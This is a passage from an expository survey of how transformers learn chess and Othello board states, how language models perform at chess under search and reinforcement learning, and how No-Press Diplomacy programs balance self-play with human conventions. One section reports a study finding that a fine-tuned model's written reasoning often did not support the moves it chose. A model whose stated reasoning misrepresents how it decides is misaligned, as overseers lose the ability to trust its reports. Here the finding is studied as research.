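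A stricter test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, since the same continuations are legal after both. Othello-GPT passed 98 per cent of the time when trained on random games, but almost never when trained on championship games. The test may be too strict for a model that imitates people, because two routes to the same board can be evidence of different players, who would continue differently.

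Vafa and colleagues avoided that difficulty with a second test, in which they replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones and checked whether it could finish the game legally. With one move in ten replaced, the model trained on random games succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the one trained on championship games 5 per cent. The championship model had also trained on far fewer games, about 110,000 instead of 20 million, so the gap could be due to human play, too little data, or both.

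Chess models trained on millions of human games are more robust, but they fail too. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested each against an adversary that chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every model made illegal moves. One of the most robust, trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, made an illegal move in just under 40 per cent of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86 per cent of games that began with 30 random moves by each side. A single illegal move among dozens was enough for a game to count.

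Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board read by their probes had little effect on the models' moves. When they chose moves to confuse the probe, the Lichess model sometimes replied illegally, but the probe's board correctly showed about four in five of these replies to be illegal. This seems to contradict Karvonen's interventions, but Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, by which point a model may have finished using the board. Karvonen's results fit that explanation. In his smaller model, 85.5 per cent of moves were legal on the altered board when he edited only the best middle layer, compared with 42.5 per cent when he edited only the last, about the same as with no edit.

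A model may fail in unfamiliar positions because it has no general procedure for updating the board and relies on many separate rules, each covering a few squares. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 2024 analysis that found Othello-GPT's internal board was fragmented, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules in individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, in the second half of a game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in Othello, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But altering the internal board still changed the model's moves in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the shortcut and the board. Local rules are also compatible with an internal board, since the model may use the rules to compute it.

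Tests with unusual positions can separate a model's knowledge of the rules from its ability to track pieces. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a model that receives each position in full and learned to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. The researchers removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens. When the model was tested on such positions, 97 per cent of its moves were still legal, but it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in ordinary positions. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal and 2 per cent matched Stockfish's preferred move.

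The model also played two variants of chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, its rating on Lichess was about the same as in standard chess, although it did worse against Stockfish. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 96 per cent of its moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against weak programs. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to new situations much better than its ability to choose good ones.

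Models trained only on move lists form an internal board and use it to choose moves, but it can be incomplete and becomes less reliable in positions unlike those in the training data. Researchers can check it against the actual board because, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) notes, the moves define the board exactly. The models' estimate of player skill is closer than the internal board to what a poker model needs, because a player's moves make some ratings more likely than others without identifying the exact rating, much as a player's bets do for hidden cards.

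## Experiments with search, reinforcement learning and general-purpose models at chess

Researchers have tried to use search and reinforcement learning to improve on chess policies learned by imitation. They have also tested general-purpose models, whose only chess training is the games and chess writing in their training text.

### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues whatever text it receives instead of replying in a conversation. Within days, users reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, although OpenAI's chat model GPT-4 could hardly play. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, explained that this was surprising because designers of strong chess models had previously needed to build in the board, the pieces and the rules, and then train the model against itself. In *Debunking the Chessboard*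 (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tried to reproduce the reports and put the rating nearer 1700, though illegal moves cut some games short. The model gave its moves without writing out any reasoning.

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models at chess against the weakest level of Stockfish. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the models ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-3.5, and only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Dynomight proposed four explanations in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Large models might learn chess from general text and then lose that ability when developers train them to follow instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have been trained on more chess games than the others. Its architecture might suit chess better. Or different kinds of training data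 might compete, so that a model plays well only if chess games make up a large enough share of its data.

A week later Dynomight tried changing the prompts. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) reports that the chat model GPT-4o played nearly as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct once the prompt included examples and told it to repeat the list of moves before choosing one. A few examples can't teach a model chess, so GPT-4o must already have had much of the ability, and training it to chat had not destroyed that ability.

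The conversational format seems to have been a large part of the problem. Unlike a question in a conversation, a bare list of moves looks like the game records in the training text. Format also mattered in fine-tuning, where the chat version of GPT-3.5 learned chess much better from games in a single block of text than from games split into alternating messages. The second explanation may also be partly right, since OpenAI's training data included chess games filtered by the players' ratings. Like Karvonen's models after random opening moves, a chat model can play below its ability because of the text it is continuing.

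### Benchmarks and ratings

Many newer general-purpose models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In August 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind introduced Game Arena, a platform where such models play strategic games, initially chess and later also poker. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won the opening chess exhibition. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* notes that even the leading models there often answered with illegal moves or simple blunders.

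*LLM Chess* (2025) used a much weaker opponent, a program that moves at random. Many leading models still failed to finish their games or to win consistently, and reasoning models did clearly better than the rest. The leaderboard adds games against Dragon, a chess program with levels of known strength, to produce ratings.

The benchmark ChessQA asks separate questions, from where the pieces stand to which side is winning. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) followed its method to test models on 900 tactical puzzles, counting only the first move. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 30 per cent and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75 per cent. GPT-5 solved 77 per cent and wrote about 12,000 tokens per puzzle, while its chat version solved 38 per cent and wrote about 900 tokens. Scores can also depend on how a test collects the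 answers. In October 2026, after an outside audit, the research group Epoch AI revised its chess puzzle benchmark to remind models that stop before submitting a move.

The newest ratings come from October 2026, when Bhaskar and colleagues estimated 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 1822 for the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight chess programs rated from 1978 to 2865. Under the standard Elo formula, the top two ratings correspond to about 10 and 7.5 points out of 32. Those two ratings have standard errors of roughly 90 Elo points, so the gap between Gemini and Sol could be due to chance.

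The researchers also counted mistakes, meaning moves that lower a player's expected score by at least 10 percentage points. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini avoided a mistake 89 per cent of the time and Sol 87 per cent. At those rates, a player would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game.

Sol's 2071 and the 1700 of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct come from different pools of opponents, so the gap of some 370 points is not a reliable measure of how much models improved in three years. Ratings of the same model can differ widely between pools. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues has two Lichess ratings almost 600 points apart, and Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, gave it a third rating, 2926, from their own tournament.

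### Search around the model and search in its text

Schultz and colleagues built a 2.7-billion-parameter model that could supply everything a search program needs. They trained it on text descriptions of positions in chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. The training data included no ordinary prose, so the model can't discuss a game. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions from standard games and 54 billion move evaluations by Stockfish.

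Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each, on a scale of 64 steps, all in one pass. On random boards that never occur in normal play, it wrote the correct new position 99.6 per cent of the time. It also learned to give Stockfish's top move, which lets it finish won games without Stockfish's help. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues had needed that help.

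In *external search*, a separate program builds a tree of continuations and calls the model whenever it reaches a new position. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short explorations called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

average result + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

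The average comes from earlier simulations through that move. *P* is the move's prior probability, which the search bases on the model's estimates, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number to the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for a promising move that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search visits that move more often.

When a simulation reaches an untried move, the model writes the resulting position and evaluates the replies. The value of the best reply becomes the value of that position for the player to move, and the program uses it to update the averages along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. If the model's output breaks the required format, the program abandons that branch. This check would not catch a position that is wrong but correctly formatted, though the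 accuracy tests suggest such errors are rare.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | Not listed |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Search therefore added almost 300 points to a model that was already strong. It needed far fewer simulations than AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, which used about 10,000, while traditional programs examine up to millions of positions. But each simulation calls a large model, and at the highest setting a move took 12 minutes. The rating scale comes from Stockfish's ratings in fast games. The model could not play at that speed, so Schultz and colleagues warn that the figures are inaccurate. The gain over the model without search is more reliable, since all the versions played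 in the same tournament.

In *internal search*, the model itself writes the search tree as text in a single answer. The researchers converted search trees annotated by Stockfish into a compact notation and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of these trees and its earlier training data. The prompt sets how many moves to consider in each position and how many moves ahead to look. In one example, the model initially ranks a move to d6 highest, then writes out the replies to its top three moves and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

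Playing strength rose with the length of the search, though the researchers show this only as a curve and don't state the total gain. They tested trees of up to four moves per position and two moves deep. They stopped a game once either side led by the equivalent of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. A model can therefore learn to carry out a search in addition to imitating its result, but this experiment doesn't show that internal search matches external search. Both methods also rely on the position and the move fully determining the next position, which isn't true when cards are hidden.

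### Reinforcement learning on general-purpose models

Schultz and colleagues' model had little knowledge beyond games. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started with general-purpose models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters and tried to improve them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. In the prompt, they gave the model the position and every legal move, and asked it to reason in writing before choosing one.

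The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle position. The training method, GRPO, scores answer *i* by comparing its reward *r*ᵢ with those of the whole group:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that position. This is common when only the best move earns a point, because a weak model may miss it in all eight answers. Two of the three models failed to learn at all with that reward.

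Hwang and colleagues therefore also tried a graded reward based on the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. Poor moves now received different rewards, and training worked better than before. It also worked better than training the models directly on the correct moves. But the models levelled off at solving 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles, where every move had to be right. Chess models rated about 1800 solve 66.5 per cent, and the transformer that supplied the rewards solves 95.4 per cent.

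One possible reason was that the models didn't know how to reason about chess. The researchers fine-tuned two of them on about 1,000 solutions written by o3 and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but one plateaued at a similar level to before and the other did worse.

Two further tests suggested that the models lacked basic chess knowledge. Hwang and colleagues gave the untrained models a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position, and no model ever answered correctly. When asked which of two moves was better, the best model was right 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. Reinforcement learning also failed when the prompt left out the legal moves.

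One printed answer shows the problem. After training with the graded reward, the 7-billion-parameter model was given a position in which White has a queen and no rooks. It wrote about "two queens and the rook on the first rank" and then captured a pawn that Black defended twice, which loses the queen. White could have taken an undefended rook instead.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model has already learned. Their evidence fits this, but they trained for only 150 steps, a single pass through 19,200 positions, so a much longer run might have achieved more.

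Tang and colleagues reached a better result by teaching the model more chess first. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Stockfish's solutions to chess puzzles and told it to explain each one as if it were discovering the answer for itself, a method they call *master distillation*. After training on about 39,000 of these explanations, a 4-billion-parameter model that had solved almost no puzzles solved 40.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 48.1 per cent. Only the correct move earned a reward, but the model now found that move often enough to learn from it. In *ChessArena* (2025), two 8-billion-parameter models similarly trained on chess discussions and recorded play before reinforcement learning.

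The finished model, C1-4B, solved more of the puzzles than its teacher, which solved 40.8 per cent. The comparison slightly favours C1-4B, because it had learned from Stockfish's solutions, while its teacher had to find the moves without help. Most of the improvement came from imitation, as Hwang and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning lowered the score on the hardest puzzles from 26 to 22 per cent.

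C1-4B was good at puzzles but lost all 32 whole games when Bhaskar and colleagues tested it. In ordinary positions, it avoided a mistake only 39 per cent of the time. A puzzle always contains a winning move, usually a forcing one, so a model trained only on puzzles has little practice in positions where the right move is quiet.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* examines how the imitation stage affects a model's later reasoning. It uses a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as two that Hwang and colleagues trained. One version learned to name the best move in a position. Another learned to write the best line of play, four to six moves by the two sides in turn, followed by the expected change in Stockfish's evaluation. Both versions were then trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, such as finding the best move or listing a piece's legal moves.

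The two versions reached similar scores, but their reasoning differed. The researchers had another language model judge whether each written argument supported the move that followed. After reinforcement learning, the best-move version's arguments often did not support its moves, even though the moves had improved. It must have chosen them through a process its text did not describe. In the version trained on lines of play, the reasoning and the move usually agreed, and training was more stable. Writing out a line requires a model to track the board and judge the result, which may be why its later reasoning helped it choose moves.

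Even when a model's reasoning agrees with its move, the model may have written the reasoning to fit a move it already favoured. To find out, researchers would have to alter the reasoning and see whether the move changed, as Karvonen did with his models' internal representations of the board.

The study also found that training on full-sentence descriptions of Stockfish's searches made the model worse. A smaller model trained on these descriptions came to predict 71 per cent of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 24 per cent for lines of play, because most of the tokens in the descriptions belonged to stock phrases. The search trees that Schultz and colleagues used contained almost nothing except moves and evaluations, which may explain why theirs helped.

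The study's best model was trained on both best moves and lines of play. It outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on several of the tasks, but it played poorly against o3 in full games. The researchers suspect that its training data included too few opening positions.

### QUEEN

Bhaskar and colleagues gave a language model chess knowledge by connecting it to a chess network. Their system, QUEEN, combines a Leela network of 240 million parameters, which plays at close to superhuman strength without search, with SmolLM3, a general-purpose model of 3 billion parameters trained on little chess. The Leela network processes the position and produces a list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Extra layers inserted into the language model let it use these activations as it writes each word. These layers, called the bridge, have about 470 million parameters.

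At first the language model has no idea what Leela's activations mean. The researchers taught it with questions that a program could generate and check, in four stages:

1. where the pieces stand now, such as which pieces are on the g-file;
2. what the pieces can do now, such as which of them can give check;
3. where the pieces will stand after one to eight given moves;
4. what the pieces will be able to do after those moves.

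Only the bridge and some new tokens for squares and pieces changed during this stage. On new questions, accuracy was almost 100 per cent for the two types about the positions of pieces, 99 per cent for current moves and 96 per cent for future moves.

Next, the system learned to explain its choices from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol. Each explanation gives a best move, the expected continuation, two other promising moves and an evaluation. At this point, its rating was 1782.

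The seven rounds of improvement that followed apply an old idea from game theory. The value of a position depends on the values of the positions one move later:

*V*(*s*) = max over moves *a* of [1 − *V*(*s*ₐ)],

where *V* is the expected score for the player to move, from 0 to 1, and *s*ₐ is the position after move *a*. The subtraction is necessary because the opponent moves next. QUEEN does the same with explanations. It proposes three moves, writes an explanation of the position after each, and a second language model combines these into a new explanation of the original position. The system then trains on the result, so that next time it can produce in one step what had required looking ahead.

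Stockfish checks the process. If all three proposed moves are bad, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst of them. If a later explanation contains a mistake, the procedure restarts from that explanation's position. A new explanation enters the training data only if Stockfish rates its line at least as good as the old one, and Stockfish's evaluation replaces the system's. Each round produced between 150,000 and 283,000 examples.

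The rating rose from 1782 through 2024, 2187 and 2346 to 2539, fell to 2434, then rose to 2559 and 2697. Each rating is based on 32 games, so a fall this small could be chance. The final rating is close to 2730, the median for grandmasters in fast games on Lichess.

Much of this strength came from Leela's network. The researchers built a version without it that received the same position as text and was trained on the same questions. After further training on Sol's explanations, this version lost every game and chose an acceptable first move in 10 per cent of tactical puzzles, compared with 74 per cent for the full system. A version with the network but without training on the questions also lost every game, and chose an acceptable first move in 1 per cent of puzzles. The language model needed both a source of chess knowledge and training in how to read it. The researchers ran these comparisons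 before the seven rounds, so they don't show how much a model without Leela might have improved during them.

The rise of 915 points after that came mostly from the language model and the bridge. The training settings for the seven rounds cover these two parts but not Leela's network, which suggests that the network stayed the same while the rest of the system learned to use it better. Even at the end, QUEEN was weaker than the network on its own. The improvement did not depend on a leading general-purpose model either. When the researchers replaced Sol's examples with explanations that a program had assembled from Stockfish's analysis, the system started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, ahead of the original at the same stage.

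Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN was copying Leela's top move and adding an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose Leela's top move 46 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that QUEEN selects moves independently, but the test is weak because even a slightly inaccurate copy would often choose a different move when the best moves are almost tied.

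The explanations improved less than the moves. GPT-5.6-Sol graded them from 1 to 5 on how accurately they used chess concepts such as forks and pins. QUEEN scored 2.76, while Sol's own explanations scored 3.61. Sol's grades may be biased towards its own style, but the researchers acknowledge the weakness and attribute it to their method, because Stockfish can reject bad moves but nothing in the seven rounds checks the explanations.

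## Diplomacy without messages: experiments with imitation and self-play

Search and self-play make chess programs stronger whether or not their moves resemble a person's. In Diplomacy a player needs allies, so a program whose moves make no sense to people may do badly with them even if it plays well against copies of itself. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested this in a version of the game without messages, called No Press or Gunboat.

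Paquette and colleagues removed the messages so that a program could learn the mechanics of the game before handling natural language. Players of this version still communicate through their orders. For example, supporting another power's unit can propose an alliance, and a convoy order towards Switzerland, which no unit can enter, can propose a draw. But players coordinate less well through orders than through messages. In human games, about one support order in seven helps another power, with or without messages. Such support made the difference between success and failure 23.6 per cent of the time when players could talk privately, and 7.7 per cent when they could not.

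With one later exception, the systems in this section were not language models. They received an encoding of the map and produced orders. They matter for language models because they supplied the planning method Cicero needed.

Most of the experiments score a drawn game by squaring each player's number of supply centres:

score of player *i* = Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²

If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. An outright winner scores 100 per cent. In the usual test, one copy of a program plays against six copies of another, and it has to beat the 14.3 per cent that seven equally good players would average.

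### Imitation, then one turn of search

The first system, DipNet, learned by imitation from the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected. It chooses orders one unit at a time, so that later orders can fit earlier ones. When the researchers supplied the player's earlier orders for the same turn, DipNet predicted the next order correctly 61.3 per cent of the time. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5 per cent of the time. That was enough to beat Albert, the best rule-based program. DipNet won 28.9 per cent of its games against six Alberts, while Albert won 5.8 per cent against six DipNets.

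Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play. Its overall rating hardly changed, but it cooperated less effectively. 5.3 per cent of its supports for other powers made a difference, compared with 10.2 per cent for the version that only imitated people.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, added search to an imitation policy. They trained the policy on 46,148 games, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings, and trained the same network to estimate the final scores from a position. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so their program, SearchBot, considers only those the imitation policy rates most likely, usually five combinations for each unit the player controls. To value a choice of orders by all seven players, it plays on for two or three turns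 with the imitation policy and then estimates the final scores.

SearchBot chooses among these candidates by *regret matching*. Every simulated player starts by choosing at random. After each round, the program calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the player's current policy, and adds the difference to that action's running total, its regret R(*a*). In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

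P(*a*) = max(0, R(*a*)) / Σ max(0, R(*b*))

After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the policies approach an equilibrium for the current turn. Gray and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much any player could still gain by changing actions.

Looking one turn ahead raised the score against six DipNets from 20.2 per cent for the imitation policy to 51.1 per cent for SearchBot. In 116 anonymous games on the site webDiplomacy, SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

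Gray and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that people might learn to exploit. They invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play repeatedly against six copies of each program. The experts averaged 39.1 per cent against DipNets but only 5.7 per cent against SearchBots. A trained program scored at least 42 per cent against six copies of a network that imitated SearchBot, though SearchBot itself is probably harder to beat.

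Another program, BRBot, also searched one turn ahead, but it assumed that everyone else would follow the imitation policy and chose the best reply. It scored 67.3 per cent against six DipNets, better than SearchBot. This advantage depended on its opponents following that policy. Against six SearchBots, BRBot scored 11.1 per cent, while SearchBot scored 17.2 per cent against six BRBots.

### Self-play without human games

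SearchBot still relied on human games for its candidate orders and its estimates of the score. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned without them. DORA started with two randomly initialized networks, one to propose orders and one to estimate scores. On each turn of self-play, it used regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among the proposed orders, then trained both networks on the result.

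A program that learns from scratch may never propose the orders it needs. In one position where France seems to be winning, Austria has exactly two combinations of orders that dislodge a crucial French army. A random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also tests small changes to good combinations, giving new orders to units around one point on the map, and adds any that improve the result to its list of candidates.

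The researchers first tested DORA in a popular two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It played 26 games against leading human specialists and scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria. Self-play without human data produced a superhuman player, much as it had in chess.

The outcome was quite different in the seven-player game. The table gives the percentage score of one copy of the row's program against six copies of the column's program. The last program used the same kind of training as DORA, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human network to propose orders during self-play.

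| One copy of | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-started program | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

A lone outsider scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA, but a lone DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots. Against six DipNets, DORA scored 22.8 per cent and SearchBot 49.4 per cent. DORA could therefore play well, but it was much stronger among its own copies than among programs that had learned from people.

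The researchers also trained DORA a second time, changing only the random starting point. One copy from the first run scored 7.5 per cent against six from the second, and one copy from the second scored 3.2 per cent against six from the first. Both runs used the same training method, so worse training can't explain either loss, and the two must have learned incompatible ways to play.

### Why two-player games are different

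This can't happen between equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value *v*. The first player's equilibrium policy earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the second player's equilibrium policy holds any opponent to at most *v*. So if two training runs reach different equilibria, and the first player from one run meets the second player from the other, the first player earns exactly *v* on average, even if neither player knows which equilibrium the other has learned.

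The guarantee covers only equilibrium policies, and a strong policy may not be one. The two-player DORA could beat leading specialists, but a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained solely to beat it won 90.5 per cent of the games, so DORA was still far from equilibrium.

With more players, even exact equilibria can clash. The seven scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100 per cent, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Suppose France and Germany each have an army next to an enemy province with a single defender. They can take it if one attacks and the other supports the attack:

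| | Germany supports | Germany attacks |
|---|---|---|
| France supports | Nothing happens | Germany takes the province |
| France attacks | France takes the province | Both attacks fail |

For simplicity, suppose both allies gain 1 if either captures the province and 0 otherwise. There are two equilibria without randomness: France attacks with German support, or Germany attacks with French support. In each, a player who changes orders alone gets 0. But if France has learned the first equilibrium and Germany the second, both attack and both get 0. More training would not help, because each is already playing its part in an equilibrium correctly.

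A full game requires many such agreements, including on which neighbour to trust and how to answer an attack. People settle these questions by convention, and nothing in self-play steers a program toward the same conventions. Language is the extreme case, because a program would not invent English by playing against itself.

Regret matching has the same limitation. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium. With more players, it is guaranteed to reach only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This guarantee applies within a group whose members have adapted to one another, so it does not extend to a player who joins a different group. In practice, the problem may not arise in some multiplayer games. In the paper on Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that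 self-play succeeded at multiplayer poker because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

### Planning anchored to human play

SearchBot used human games to select candidate orders, but its regret matching then ignored how likely a person was to choose each one. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept that information in the search. Their method, piKL, assumes that each player tries to maximise

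expected score − λ × D(π, *h*),

where π is the player's policy, *h* is the policy learned from human games, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from *h*:

D(π, *h*) = Σ π(*a*) × log(π(*a*) / *h*(*a*))

The number λ sets the cost of departing from human play. If each action has a fixed expected value Q(*a*), the best policy follows directly. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so Q(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/*h*(*a*)) must be the same for every action. Solving for the probabilities gives

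P(*a*) ∝ *h*(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ),

which the program rescales so that they add up to 1.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, but the first is worth 0 and the second 1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.23. The program plays the better action more often than people do, but still usually plays the one people favour. With λ = 0.1, the second weight becomes 0.1 × e¹⁰, about 2,200, and the program plays the second action more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

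If two actions have the same value, the exponential factors cancel and their relative probabilities depend only on human habit, which is how the method handles conventions. If German players usually give support in the position described above, programs playing France and Germany both start by expecting that support, so the matching orders have the higher value for each.

In a real turn, the values depend on what the other players do, so the program calculates a policy for every player, recalculates the values against those policies, and repeats. The useful settings of λ are much smaller than in the example, since scores run from 0 to 1 and most reasonable orders differ only slightly. An advantage of one percentage point multiplies an action's weight by 1.1 when λ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.001.

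When Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ at 0.001, it beat unanchored search by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy. DORA's predictions were right only 29.1 per cent of the time.

Anchoring added less strength than search did. When the researchers drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, the imitation policy scored 7.9 per cent, an unanchored search using the same networks scored 31.3 per cent, and the anchored search scored 32.9 per cent. The last two figures have standard errors of 0.7 points, so the gap between them could be due to chance. At this stage, anchoring more clearly helped to model how people play.

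A similar approach improved predictions in chess. Jacob and colleagues added a short tree search to Maia, a family of networks that imitate Lichess players of particular ratings. For players rated about 1900, the search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, and the gain was smaller for weaker players. This is further evidence that strong players' moves depend partly on calculation that pure imitation misses. The researchers also noted that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the players they imitate, while the strongest plays worse than its players in all but the fastest games, a pattern similar to that in *Transcendence*.

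Several of the same researchers later used the method to train a program for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) kept the human policy fixed as the anchor throughout training so that the program could not drift away from human conventions. Cicero used variants of piKL to predict the other players' orders and plan its own.

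The exception among these systems is a language model that learned from the planner. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to read the position as text and write one unit's order at a time. They trained it on games played by DipNet, weighting each example by values from a piKL search. Like the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish, it distilled the results of a search. In the game without messages, it outperformed Cicero with 1.5 per cent as much training data, a figure that relies on an estimate of Cicero's data from its use of graphics processors.

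### Diplodocus among people

Jacob and colleagues had used the anchor only during play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used it throughout self-play. They trained their program, Diplodocus, in much the same way as DORA, but with anchored planning instead of regret matching.

They also stopped using a single λ for every player. In each round of planning, the program draws a random λ for each simulated player, so it prepares for some opponents who follow human habits closely and others who mainly pursue the best result. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ, which leaves it freer to depart from human habits than the fairly human opponents it simulates.

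The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named after the range of λ in training. In games among a varied population of programs, the two versions scored 29 and 28 per cent respectively. The human-started program from the DORA experiments scored 20 per cent and DORA 13 per cent, although all four used the same network architecture. An earlier self-play program, from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), scored 9 per cent. During training, Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human orders well, whereas DORA's play became less like people's.

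A tournament of 200 games followed, each with six people and one program. The players knew that one of them was a program, but not which one. The organisers paid the 62 human participants by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude. BRBot, a program new to this tournament, was trained to play the best response to players who follow the human-imitation policy. The rankings include only the 43 participants, counting programs, who played at least five games.

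| Participant | Elo rank | Average score, % (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27 ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25 ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26 ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23 ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13 ± 3 | 50 |

The researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. It confirms with real players what the matches between programs had suggested, that a program can master its own version of the game and still be mediocre among people.

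Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program had played them. All three criticised DORA's cooperation. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do, and cited a game in which it played Turkey and repeatedly moved as if Russia would not attack. But the experts also found poor openings and tactical blunders, so unfamiliar conventions may not explain all of its losses.

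Each expert chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed sharply about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another thought it "very weak". Each expert had seen a different set of seven games by each program, which is very few for judging play that depends so much on the other six players.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes a more detailed account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero and played against Diplodocus. He recalls that when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, whereas people usually play Germany with armies. This left its border with France weak, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets.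 The opening worked because of this reaction, which self-play anchored to human games could have taught the program to expect.

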